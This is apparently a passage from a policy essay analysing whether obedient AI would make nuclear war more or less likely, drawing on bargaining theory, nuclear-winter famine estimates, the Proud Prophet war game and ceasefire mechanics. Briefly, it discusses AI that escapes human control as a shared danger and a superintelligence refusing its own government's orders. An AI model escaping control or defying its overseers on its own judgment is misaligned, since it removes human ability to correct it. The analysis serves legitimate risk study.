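Other precautions carry similar risks. A government might send its launchers out of their garrisons and drive them faster, which causes accidents. It might tell its submarines to communicate less, so an order to stop could arrive late. It might also let junior commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country might adopt such measures if it were frightened enough, even though they would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

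The evidence that fear has these effects is mixed. In the cyber-weapon games, a vulnerable command system made many players more cautious but led some teams to delegate or automate the launch decision.

Horowitz's account of AI and nuclear stability centres on how sure a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Automation can make systems faster and let them operate for longer, but it often makes them less reliable. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from the extra speed, so it has less reason to accept the risk. He thinks this may explain why senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016, when the Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear forces wanted a crew on board and said he liked "the man in the loop". Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear states such as North Korea, and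 perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

The thesis is sensible but hard to test with only nine nuclear-armed states. Russia fits it poorly, because it has a large and varied arsenal yet has pursued Poseidon and discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. He also notes that autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers, which gives them another reason to prefer machines. Some automation might strengthen a second strike, since an uncrewed submarine could stay hidden at sea much longer than a crewed one.

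If Horowitz is right, a country that gets better at finding its rival's submarines may put itself in more danger, because the rival will have more reason to automate and to launch on warning. The ability to sink submarines might still reduce the damage in a nuclear war, but if it halved the deaths and more than doubled the chance of such a war, expected deaths would rise.

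## Does AI that obeys its state make war more likely to start?

Fear of a disarming strike is one of several reasons a government might choose war. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND writes that strong historical evidence shows wars don't start by accident. If he is right, obedient AI would affect the likelihood of war mainly by changing governments' choices.

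*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the best-known account of why governments choose to fight at all. War destroys lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the outcome they expect from fighting.

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. To explain why rational leaders go to war, one has to identify what stops them from reaching or keeping a deal in that range. They may be hiding their strength or resolve, one of them may be unable to promise convincingly to keep the deal, or the stake may be impossible to divide.

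AI could also narrow the range of splits that both states would accept. If uncrewed forces cut the cost of war from $20 to $5 for each state, war is worth $45 to each, and only splits between $45 and $55 remain. A small error in judging who would win can then prevent a deal. Suppose each state thinks it has a 60% chance of winning the $100. When war costs $20, each demands at least $40, so they can still agree. When war costs $5, each demands at least $55, and no split can satisfy both. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* suggests that leaders might also expect a war that starts in cyberspace to stay there and kill few people, which would lower their estimate of its cost.

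Obedient machines may protect leaders from the consequences of war more than they protect their countries. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on what happens if AI automates scientific research, points out that a dictator with powerful AI might hope to rule without other people's support. Such a leader would have less to fear from an unpopular war.

### Hidden strength

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders badly underrated the Japanese military. Japan was willing to compromise, but it couldn't correct Russia's mistake. Fearon explains that the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and that revealing how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

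Military AI could create the same difficulty. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellites can help a rival estimate the size of a data centre but can't easily reveal what software it runs. A government that has found a flaw in an enemy's air defences can't prove it without giving the enemy a chance to repair the flaw. Cotton-Barratt expects faster research to increase the number and value of such secrets.

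In a simple bargaining game, Fearon shows that letting a state make statements about its willingness to fight doesn't change the risk of war. A state that sounds willing gets a better offer, so an unwilling state would say the same thing, and the statement carries no information. Alignment doesn't fix this, because an aligned AI diplomat will bluff whenever its government wants it to.

AI could still help correct honest mistakes about military strength. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances because an opponent refused to back down, although a rational leader should sometimes do so. He suggests that the difficulty of analysing a war may cause more disagreement about military strength than secrets do. If so, AI that analyses public evidence well could bring the two sides' estimates closer even while both keep their secrets.

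Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, goes further in her chapter of the 2025 volume, arguing that the greatest danger lies in a long period before artificial general intelligence when nobody knows how far a rival has got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer faster development, with published test results and visible amounts of computing power. Rival governments could then use AI to simulate crises under shared assumptions and see how each might misread the other.

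Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in another chapter that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. He says companies that sometimes held models back for many months now give outside testers days or weeks. Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed, and a race gives each side a reason to be less open. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't.

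### Stakes that seem impossible to divide

Fearon points out that states can usually settle even a dispute that seems to have no middle ground, such as the one over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. They can pay each other, link the dispute to another issue or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

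Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even an indivisible stake doesn't explain war. If two states toss a coin for an indivisible $100 prize, each expects $50, which is better than the $30 each expects from fighting. But after the toss, the loser has nothing and could still expect $30 from going to war, and the states have no way to make the loser accept the result.

AI might create new disputes of this kind. Cotton-Barratt imagines one side that opposes anyone having powerful AI and another determined to build it. He also thinks AI could help by finding ways to divide things that only seem indivisible.

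### When a promise isn't enough

A commitment problem can cause war even when both governments know everything about each other. Suppose a state is about to fall behind its rival. It would win a war today with probability 0.5, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake in the fighting, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the stake to it.

If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer now is the entire stake for the present period, which makes up 0.2 of the total value. Once the rival is stronger, it will concede only enough to prevent a war then. That is the declining state's new odds of winning minus the 0.1 that war would cost it. This later time makes up the other 0.8 of the value, so

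value of peace = 0.2 + 0.8 × (later odds − 0.1)

The declining state attacks if its odds will fall below 0.35. Peace is worth 0.44 to it if they will fall to 0.4, which is enough to keep it from fighting, but only 0.28 if they will fall to 0.2.

The war in the second case is a waste for both sides. The rising state gets 0.4 from fighting and would get 0.72 from peace, so it would promise its rival a larger share later. Any share between 25% and 50% would leave both better off than war. But the declining state knows that once the rising state is stronger, nothing stops it from cutting the share to 10%. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects an invasion.

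The result depends heavily on how quickly power shifts and how much war costs.

| What the declining state expects | Value of fighting now | Value of peace | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds fall to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Peace |
| Odds fall to 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | War |
| Odds fall to 0.4, but so soon that the present makes up only 0.05 of the value | 0.40 | 0.335 | War |
| Odds fall to 0.2 in three equal steps | 0.40 | 0.44 at the first step | Peace |
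| Odds fall to 0.2, and war costs each side 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Peace |

In the fourth row, the rising state has time after each step to make another concession before the next step, and peace holds at the later steps too. This fits Powell's finding that large, rapid shifts in power cause war. AI that speeds up research could turn a gradual decline into a sudden one, even if every system involved is perfectly obedient.

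Some historical evidence supports this. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, fought to stop a rival from growing stronger. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War on its own, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

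A similar problem arises if attacking first improves a state's odds. In the example, the two sides' combined losses from war equal 0.2 of the value of the stake. If either state would win with probability 0.6 by attacking and 0.4 by defending, only one deal remains that neither is tempted to break. If the advantage is any larger, no such deal exists, although both states would still prefer peace. Fearon thinks these advantages usually make other disputes harder to settle and rarely cause wars on their own.

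### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its author thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain an advantage so large that other countries can't restrain it. Other governments might accept this if the leading country could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone. Without that guarantee, they might attack before it develops superintelligence.

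Rivals fear a state's lead in superintelligence partly because they expect the AI to obey, so they have to worry about what that state wants. If everyone expected the AI to escape control, it would endanger its owner as well as the rivals.

*AI and the Probability of Conflict* is more optimistic. It describes a leading power, the Hegemon, and a weaker one, the Challenger. The Challenger is too weak to stop the Hegemon from pulling far ahead, and the threat of nuclear retaliation deters the Hegemon from attacking if the Challenger is about to take the lead. The post compares this with the years when the Soviet Union was building its first bomb. Some prominent Americans and Britons, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, reportedly favoured a preventive attack, but the United States did not launch one.

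The argument about the Challenger is incomplete because a weak state may fight despite poor odds if it expects much worse ones later. In the power-shift example, a state with a 40% chance of winning today gets 0.3 from fighting. If that chance is about to fall to 10%, peace is worth only 0.2, so it fights.

If progress is slower and several states have similar systems, the post gives arguments on both sides. Undetectable AI intrusions would make agreements hard to enforce and could lead to constant small attacks meant to hold back a rival's economy. But the political scientist Samuel Huntington thought races to improve weapons were less dangerous than races to build more of them, because a new invention can put the trailing state ahead, which makes a permanent lead less likely. AI progress fits this argument in that it comes partly from better ideas, but it also depends on how many chips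 a country can buy.

The best reason for optimism is the damage a nuclear war would do. In his own chapter of the 2025 volume, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A much richer rival with better drones would still risk nuclear retaliation if it invaded. In the power-shift example, if war does each side damage worth more than 0.3 of the stake, the declining state prefers peace however far its odds of winning will fall. In most disputes, nuclear war would do far more damage than that.

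The exception is a dispute in which a government thinks its survival is at stake, because even enormous losses may then seem acceptable. Mueller emphasises that a leader's beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what it can do, so a frightened government might attack even if Fearon is right.

A rival may also have better options than war. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies take the lead, steal or copy their results, and put the technology to use faster. Attacking those companies would then be self-defeating. Mueller also co-wrote *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* with three RAND colleagues, led by Zachary Burdette. According to RAND, the article examines how AI might contribute to war, beginning with shifts in the balance of power. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette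 and Demelash ask whether states might fight to secure AI's advantages as well as to deny them to rivals. So the leader might attack too, for instance to stop others from catching up.

An all-out war to stop a rival's AI therefore seems unlikely between states that trust their nuclear deterrents. Smaller attacks are easier to imagine, such as hacking a data centre, sabotaging its power supply or killing researchers.

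### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on the threat of such attacks. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as they call it, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. They compare it with mutual assured destruction, in which each side's ability to retaliate deters nuclear attack.

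In the power-shift example, sabotage could turn a sudden fall in a state's odds into a gradual one that the state could accept without fighting. But it might also tempt states that would otherwise have accepted a modest decline, because they would expect to lose much less from sabotage than from war.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a bid for dominance may look like a company training its next model. Punishing a saboteur is also difficult because, as Mueller notes, a cyberattack may be hard to trace. Mueller adds that a state losing the race might gladly see both sides' AI programmes damaged if its rival lost more, so the threat of an equal response wouldn't deter it.

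Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the threat to sabotage superintelligence "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage can be self-defence. This reply is somewhat persuasive if a rival is close to dominance, but the sabotaged state is likely to see its programme as defensive and may retaliate anyway.

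Sabotage also requires enough warning. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research group IAPS, argues that if superintelligence emerges over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, although an unexpected breakthrough might catch it unprepared. It adds that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If so, the rival has less reason to sabotage.

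*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if both sides cooperate, but whatever one side does, the other does better by sabotaging it. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. Repetition often helps players cooperate because each can punish cheating in the next round. It might fail here because an attack could leave the victim unable to retaliate, as in Fearon's example of two gunslingers, where one can shoot the other in the back.

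Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when the players also face shared dangers, including misuse of AI and AI that escapes human control. Reliable alignment would remove the second danger, which would be very good in itself but would also give rivals one less reason to cooperate.

Other researchers prefer to make a rival's progress less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. This strategy doesn't depend on winning the AI race or slowing it down.

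In the example, a state that can keep its later odds above 0.35 has no reason to attack, so resilience could prevent war even if neither side trusts the other. But resilience costs money early on, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

### Inspectors, negotiators and arbiters

AI might also fix the bargaining failures directly. Cotton-Barratt considers AI-assisted arms inspection and automated negotiation among the most promising applications. An AI inspector might examine one government's data centre and tell its rival only whether the centre complied with an agreed limit. Governments that would never admit foreign experts might accept such an inspector.

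Inspection helps most when each side overrates its own strength, but it can backfire when a state underestimates its own decline. If the declining state in the example expected its odds to fall to 0.4, and an inspector revealed that they would fall to 0.2, this accurate information would lead it to start a war it would otherwise have avoided. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also warns that learning more about a rival's AI could increase fear.

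The post also suggests better lie detection, to show whether leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign. This would expose a leader who is already planning to cheat, but the power-shift example involves no lying. A leader may sincerely promise to be generous, then find it convenient to stop ten years later when their state is much stronger, or be replaced by a successor who never made the promise.

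An AI arbiter with the power to enforce a treaty would address that problem more directly. If it could guarantee the declining state between 25% and 50% of the later value, neither side would want to fight. But China couldn't rely on an arbiter that obeyed the American government. The arbiter would have to keep enforcing the treaty even if the government that built it changed its mind. The techniques that make AI obey a president might also make it obey a treaty, but both sides would need to be able to check which one it obeyed. Nobody can yet check this reliably for the most capable systems, and Cotton-Barratt says that AI arbiters are still far from trustworthy enough.

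The forum post also suggests a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. That system would have its own moral limits, so it wouldn't be aligned with its government. The government might also retrain it once the rival had relaxed.

Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to rise before strong and trusted tools are ready, and so wants developers to work on these tools first. Earning governments' trust may take longer than the engineering, since they would want to see an arbiter handle small disputes before relying on it in a large one.

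A rising state could also give away some of its strength. In the nineteenth century, a power that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too, which Fearon interprets as a way to avoid a preventive attack. A country leading in AI could similarly provide chips or models to keep its rival's odds from falling below 0.35. The rival could then defend its share without relying on a promise. Cotton-Barratt likewise wants agreements to share power as well as wealth. The leader risks giving away too much. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war.

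### When war looks safer

If firmer control made conventional wars much less likely to turn nuclear, governments might start more of them. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. According to *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart described the idea in 1954, and Glenn Snyder set it out in detail in 1961. Kenneth Waltz later wrote that nuclear weapons might deter nuclear use but cause a "spate of smaller wars".

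The bargaining model helps show when this would matter. Suppose a conventional war costs each side 0.1 of the stake and a nuclear war costs each side ten times the stake. If *n* is the chance that a war turns nuclear, the expected cost to each side is

0.1 + 10 × *n*

Two equally confident states fail to find a deal only if each puts its own chance of winning above 0.5 plus this cost.

| Chance that war turns nuclear | Expected cost to each side | Confidence at which no deal is possible |
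| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 times the stake | None, even if both are certain to win |
| 4% | 0.5 times the stake | None, even if both are certain to win |
| 1% | 0.2 times the stake | Above 70% |
| 0% | 0.1 times the stake | Above 60% |

With these invented numbers, cutting the nuclear risk from 10% to 4% makes any war safer without making overconfidence more dangerous. But if the risk fell to 1%, two overconfident governments might fight. If they did, the chance of nuclear war from their dispute would rise from zero to 1%. If AI eliminated the nuclear risk entirely, they might be even more willing to fight, but only with conventional weapons.

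Firmer control could also change who gives way in a crisis. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk. A state with weaker conventional forces can win if it cares more about what is at stake. If AI removed the risk of accidental escalation, that state would have fewer ways to raise the risk in small steps, and might have to choose between backing down and deliberately using a nuclear weapon. A stronger rival that expected it to back down would have more reason to attack.

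The paradox depends on what leaders believe, so overstating AI's benefits could be as dangerous as the benefits themselves. If a government thinks the chance of nuclear escalation is 1% when it is really 10%, it may start a war it would have avoided with an accurate estimate.

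## If nuclear weapons were used, could AI reduce the number of deaths?

If a war turns nuclear, the death toll could be anywhere from thousands to billions, depending on how many weapons the two sides fire, what they hit and how the survivors respond.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were available for use, and the rest had left service. Armed forces had deployed 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. The United States and Russia have about 83% of the usable warheads, while China has about 620.

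### How fires could lead to famine

A nuclear weapon kills immediately through blast, heat and radiation. According to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a single 100-kiloton explosion, roughly seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could devastate a city for several kilometres around the blast. No health system could cope, partly because many doctors and nurses would be killed or injured.

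Many more people could die later, far from any explosion. The heat sets the city on fire, and if the fires merge into a firestorm, the rising air carries soot upwards. Soot in the lower atmosphere falls or washes out within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years and block sunlight. The land then cools, rainfall declines and harvests shrink, and countries that normally export food may keep it for themselves. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes this sequence and points out that uncertainty grows at each step.

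Xia and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known estimates of the famine, using models of the climate, crops and fisheries. In the results below, all international food trade stops, and people eat half of the grain that livestock would normally get. The last column gives the number of people who would have no food by the end of the second year if everyone else received just enough to live on.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
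| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

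The first five rows show wars between India and Pakistan. The last shows a war in which weapons hit the United States, Russia, China and four American allies. Calories from the main crops fall by 7% in the smallest war and by about 90% in the largest, where farmland cools by as much as 15°C.

Much of this famine comes from the assumption that trade stops. In the same model, stopping trade while harvests stayed normal would leave about 5% of the world, or 350 million people, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the first row, where people eat some of the grain grown for animals. If countries shared food equally, households wasted none, and people ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

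The war in the last row would also take 4,400 weapons, more than the nine nuclear-armed countries now have deployed in total. The largest National Academies scenario uses 2,000. The review suggests that a country would probably use about half its arsenal, on a mix of urban and other targets.

Other omissions, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, make the estimates too low. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), an overview for a United Nations panel, cites research suggesting that a lack of farm supplies could cut production by up to 70%, and some of this would add to the losses from cold. Soot would also damage the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia,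 a tiny number compared with deaths from famine.

### Would modern cities burn?

The fires are the most disputed step. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the war in the first row of the table in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). Their fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far short of the 5 million in the table. But the vast majority stayed below about 12 km, where the weather soon removed it, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

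Researchers who dispute earlier studies of the cooling after a nuclear war got roughly the same cooling as those studies when they started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 km. So the two sides mostly agree about how much soot at that height would cool the climate, but disagree about how much would get there. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, also traces the dispute to the source of the soot and the type of fire.

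Alan Robock, a climate scientist whose group published many of the gloomier results, objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled something like a suburb, had simulated only 40 minutes, and had left out the heat that condensing water adds to a rising plume. The Los Alamos researchers think his group's assumptions are too pessimistic. Outsiders have trouble checking the Los Alamos result because the data and code aren't easily available.

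A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020), modelled the same 100 weapons and found that both sides could be right, depending on what burned. According to ZME Science, the world cooled by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city districts burned, but little or not at all if only suburbs did. The University of Exeter reports that a different climate model also produced years of disruption after a small nuclear war at the Ukraine–Russia border. That makes the predicted effect of smoke on the climate more credible, but it can't settle the disagreement about fires.

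The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It found that the greatest uncertainties were about the fires and how people would behave afterwards, and it wants research groups to run different models on the same scenarios. The United Nations panel will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

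For now, 5 billion deaths is best read as a possible result of a very large war aimed at cities. The Los Alamos study covers 100 fairly small weapons, and a great-power war could involve thousands of larger ones, so the study is a weak reason to dismiss that estimate.

### Mass death and extinction

More than a billion people survive even in the worst case in the table. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, consider nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. Australia and New Zealand would probably do better than most countries, because both would cool less and Australian wheat might still grow. But they might have to take in refugees from hungrier places.

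Researchers have studied recovery much less than famine. Most simulations of nuclear winter end after 15 to 20 years, and Jehn found little research on the economic effects. Cotton-Barratt, in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, guesses that most technological progress would survive. He also expects the surviving powers to be more fearful and hostile, and to build powerful AI more hurriedly and less carefully. If he is right, a war that most people survived could still lead to a second catastrophe.

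### Stopping after the first weapons

In Xia and colleagues' estimates, the first weapons do the most harm. Each of the first 250 weapons of 100 kilotons leaves about 8 million people without food, on average. Each of the next 250 adds fewer than 2 million, and each of the remaining 3,900 in the largest war adds about 700,000. This comparison is crude because the targets are in different countries. But it suggests that a ceasefire would have to come very early to prevent a global famine, and that even a ceasefire after 500 explosions might spare almost 3 billion people.

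In 1983, the US government ran a secret war game, Proud Prophet, to test whether a nuclear war could stay limited. Several hundred people took part, and Thomas Schelling led the umpires. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, made the final American decisions through stand-ins to hide their involvement.

*Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, from the US Army War College's War Room, describes the game, in which half a billion people died. The Soviet side attacked Bonn with a biological agent and then invaded West Germany. When its forces started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet side did the same and the front stabilised, but both sides then used larger weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Europe. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed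 the other. They next used strategic weapons, which were aimed at military targets but also damaged cities. Finally, Weinberger ordered the all-out attack that NATO doctrine prescribed.

The Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted report, so this account relies mainly on two people who were there, Paul Bracken and Phillip Karber, and on the journalist William Langewiesche. Americans played the Soviet side, following Soviet plans as American experts understood them. The players on the U.S. side were testing a doctrine that laid out the steps of escalation in advance. The game is good evidence that a limited nuclear war can get out of control, but we can't tell from a single game how often that would happen.

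NATO's Able Archer exercise later that year followed a similar course. According to the National Security Archive, limited nuclear use failed to stop the enemy, and NATO then used many more weapons. This adds little evidence, because the exercise was meant to practise releasing nuclear weapons.

Bracken reports that Weinberger and Vessey rejected early nuclear use after Proud Prophet. American policymakers have since become more hopeful about limited strikes. In August 2026, the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby said the United States would focus on limited options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation", according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

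It isn't clear that aligned AI would have changed the outcome of Proud Prophet. The leaders chose each step themselves, and the disaster didn't depend on anyone disobeying them. They couldn't convince the enemy that a strike was meant to be the last. An AI adviser with a better understanding of Soviet doctrine could plausibly have warned Weinberger that limited strikes wouldn't produce the ceasefire the American players had assumed they would, but this is conjecture.

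### Carrying out a ceasefire

Suppose both governments agree to stop. Units that already have permission to fire, such as a commander with delegated authority or a group of drones hunting mobile launchers, could keep attacking if they don't receive the ceasefire order. A submarine still waiting for permission does no harm if it hears nothing. If 20 units already have permission and each has an independent 95% chance of receiving the order, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 will receive it.

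AI could route the order to stop fighting through whatever communication links survived. A government could also make permission to attack expire after, say, six hours unless headquarters renewed it, so that the fighting would end even if no order got through. Obedient machines would suit this rule because they would stop on time. But an enemy who learned of the rule could jam the network for six hours and then face no retaliation. The government could reduce that risk by applying the rule only to conventional weapons and limited nuclear strikes, leaving its submarines free to retaliate. None of these measures has been tested in war.

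Some weapons would explode after a ceasefire because crews can't recall a ballistic missile during its half-hour flight between continents. Each side would need to tell the other what was still in the air, or the late explosions would look like cheating. Within seconds, an AI could list the missiles and their expected impact times, and the enemy could check the list against its own radar data. If the radars still worked, this check would make the list more believable than a reassuring hotline call.

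The war might also have killed the people who could order a ceasefire. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, President Reagan's first full briefing on American nuclear war plans, in February 1982, listed Soviet leaders, their offices and bunkers among the main targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* reports that three months later he signed a directive to develop "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". The two plans conflicted, because someone on the Soviet side would have had to survive to end such a war.

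If a nuclear strike killed the president, an AI that obeys the president would have to work out who the new president was. It might obey a rogue general who continued the war, or accept nobody and keep following the dead president's last order. A government could prepare by giving the AI a ranked list of successors, secret codes to identify them, and a rule for what to do if none of them makes contact. A rule to stop attacking would be better for ending the war, but a rule to keep retaliating, as in a "dead hand" system, would be better for deterring an attack on the leaders. Alignment only ensures that the AI follows whichever rule the government chose.

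### Fewer nuclear explosions

Both sides in Proud Prophet used nuclear weapons in attacks that wrecked ports and bridges. A sufficiently accurate conventional missile can destroy a bridge without setting fire to a city. The explosive power needed to produce a given blast pressure at a target rises with the cube of the distance, so a weapon that lands half as far away needs only an eighth of the power. Half a tonne of ordinary explosive has 1/200,000 of the power of a 100-kiloton warhead, so it has to land about 58 times closer to produce the same blast pressure. If the nuclear weapon would have missed by 200 metres, the conventional one can miss by only about three.

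The physics is well established, and guided weapons can already be this accurate against fixed targets. AI might keep them accurate when the enemy jams satellite navigation, by matching camera images to a map. Whether this would save lives in a nuclear crisis is much less certain, because governments would have to choose the conventional weapon, and a conventional attack on the wrong radar or missile base could itself provoke a nuclear response.

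Missile defence could also help, mostly against very small attacks. At the 55% success rate given earlier, four interceptors would stop a single missile launched by accident about 96% of the time, if it carried no decoys and the interceptors failed independently. Stopping it could save a city and remove the reason to retaliate. AI might help spot decoys, but this is unproven. A defence large enough to matter in a bigger war might also tempt its owner to strike first.

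### Feeding the survivors

If the famine estimates are roughly right, relief could save far more people than missile defence. Jehn cites modelling in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. Countries would move crops to warmer regions, farm seaweed, build greenhouses and grow protein from microbes in tanks. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* considers how such foods could make up a balanced diet even with 150 million tonnes of soot.

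These results come from models, and Jehn acknowledges that nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. He wrote his overview with help from ALLFED, which works on these foods and so may view them favourably.

Relief would have to be fast, since the world stores only about nine months' worth of food. AI could help match seeds to the new climate, plan rations and send ships around frozen ports, a problem the Pugwash workshop raised. Researchers already do some of this planning with ordinary mathematics. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, for instance, looks at how New Zealand could feed itself if all its trade stopped. Any estimate of how much AI would speed up relief on the ground is a guess. AI would also need electricity and working data centres, many of which are in the countries most likely to be bombed, so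 relief agencies would be wise to make plans beforehand and keep copies elsewhere.

Jehn thinks the main obstacles are failures of cooperation and trade, and obedient AI could make these worse. Suppose one country grows 120% of the food it needs and an equally large neighbour grows 80%. Together they have exactly enough. But if the first government asks its AI how to protect its own people against another bad harvest, it could sensibly recommend banning exports, which would leave the neighbour without a fifth of the food it needs. Jehn sees the rice crisis of 2007–08 as a small-scale precedent. An agreement to keep trading would help more than giving each government better advice, and would be easier to negotiate before a war than after one.

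### How AI could raise the death toll

Cotton-Barratt suggests that biological weapons could be even more worrying than nuclear ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a scenario in which an engineered disease spreads without symptoms until most people have it, and they list AI that speeds up biology among the possible routes to global catastrophe. No such pandemic has happened, so estimates of the danger are judgements, and experts disagree widely. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered diseases over the coming century as high as 1 in 30, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the likelihood of extinction from them "extremely low".

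An aligned system would design a disease if its government insisted. A government has a strong reason not to release a disease that could spread back and kill its own people, but that reason would be weaker if AI also gave it a vaccine. In Proud Prophet, NATO took four days to identify the source of the biological attack on Bonn. A government in a greater hurry might retaliate against the wrong country.

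Attacks on infrastructure would kill more slowly. Jehn cites a study in which the ground freezes so deeply after a nuclear war that drinking water supplies fail across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere. If hackers used AI to shut down the remaining pumps and power stations, survivors might lose their water even where the pipes were intact. People certainly depend on these systems, but nobody knows how much damage AI-assisted hacking would add to a nuclear war.

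AI could also increase deaths from conventional fighting. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will soon kill on a catastrophic scale, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. Such swarms are still too expensive, and too hard to make in large numbers, to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction.

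AI-run factories with few human workers might remove that limit, though this is conjecture. They might also make wars last longer, because a government that runs short of soldiers has less need to make peace if it can keep replacing its losses with machines. The enemy would then have good reason to bomb the factories, and a government that was losing them might use its nuclear weapons.

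## Would agreements to keep humans in control hold in a war?

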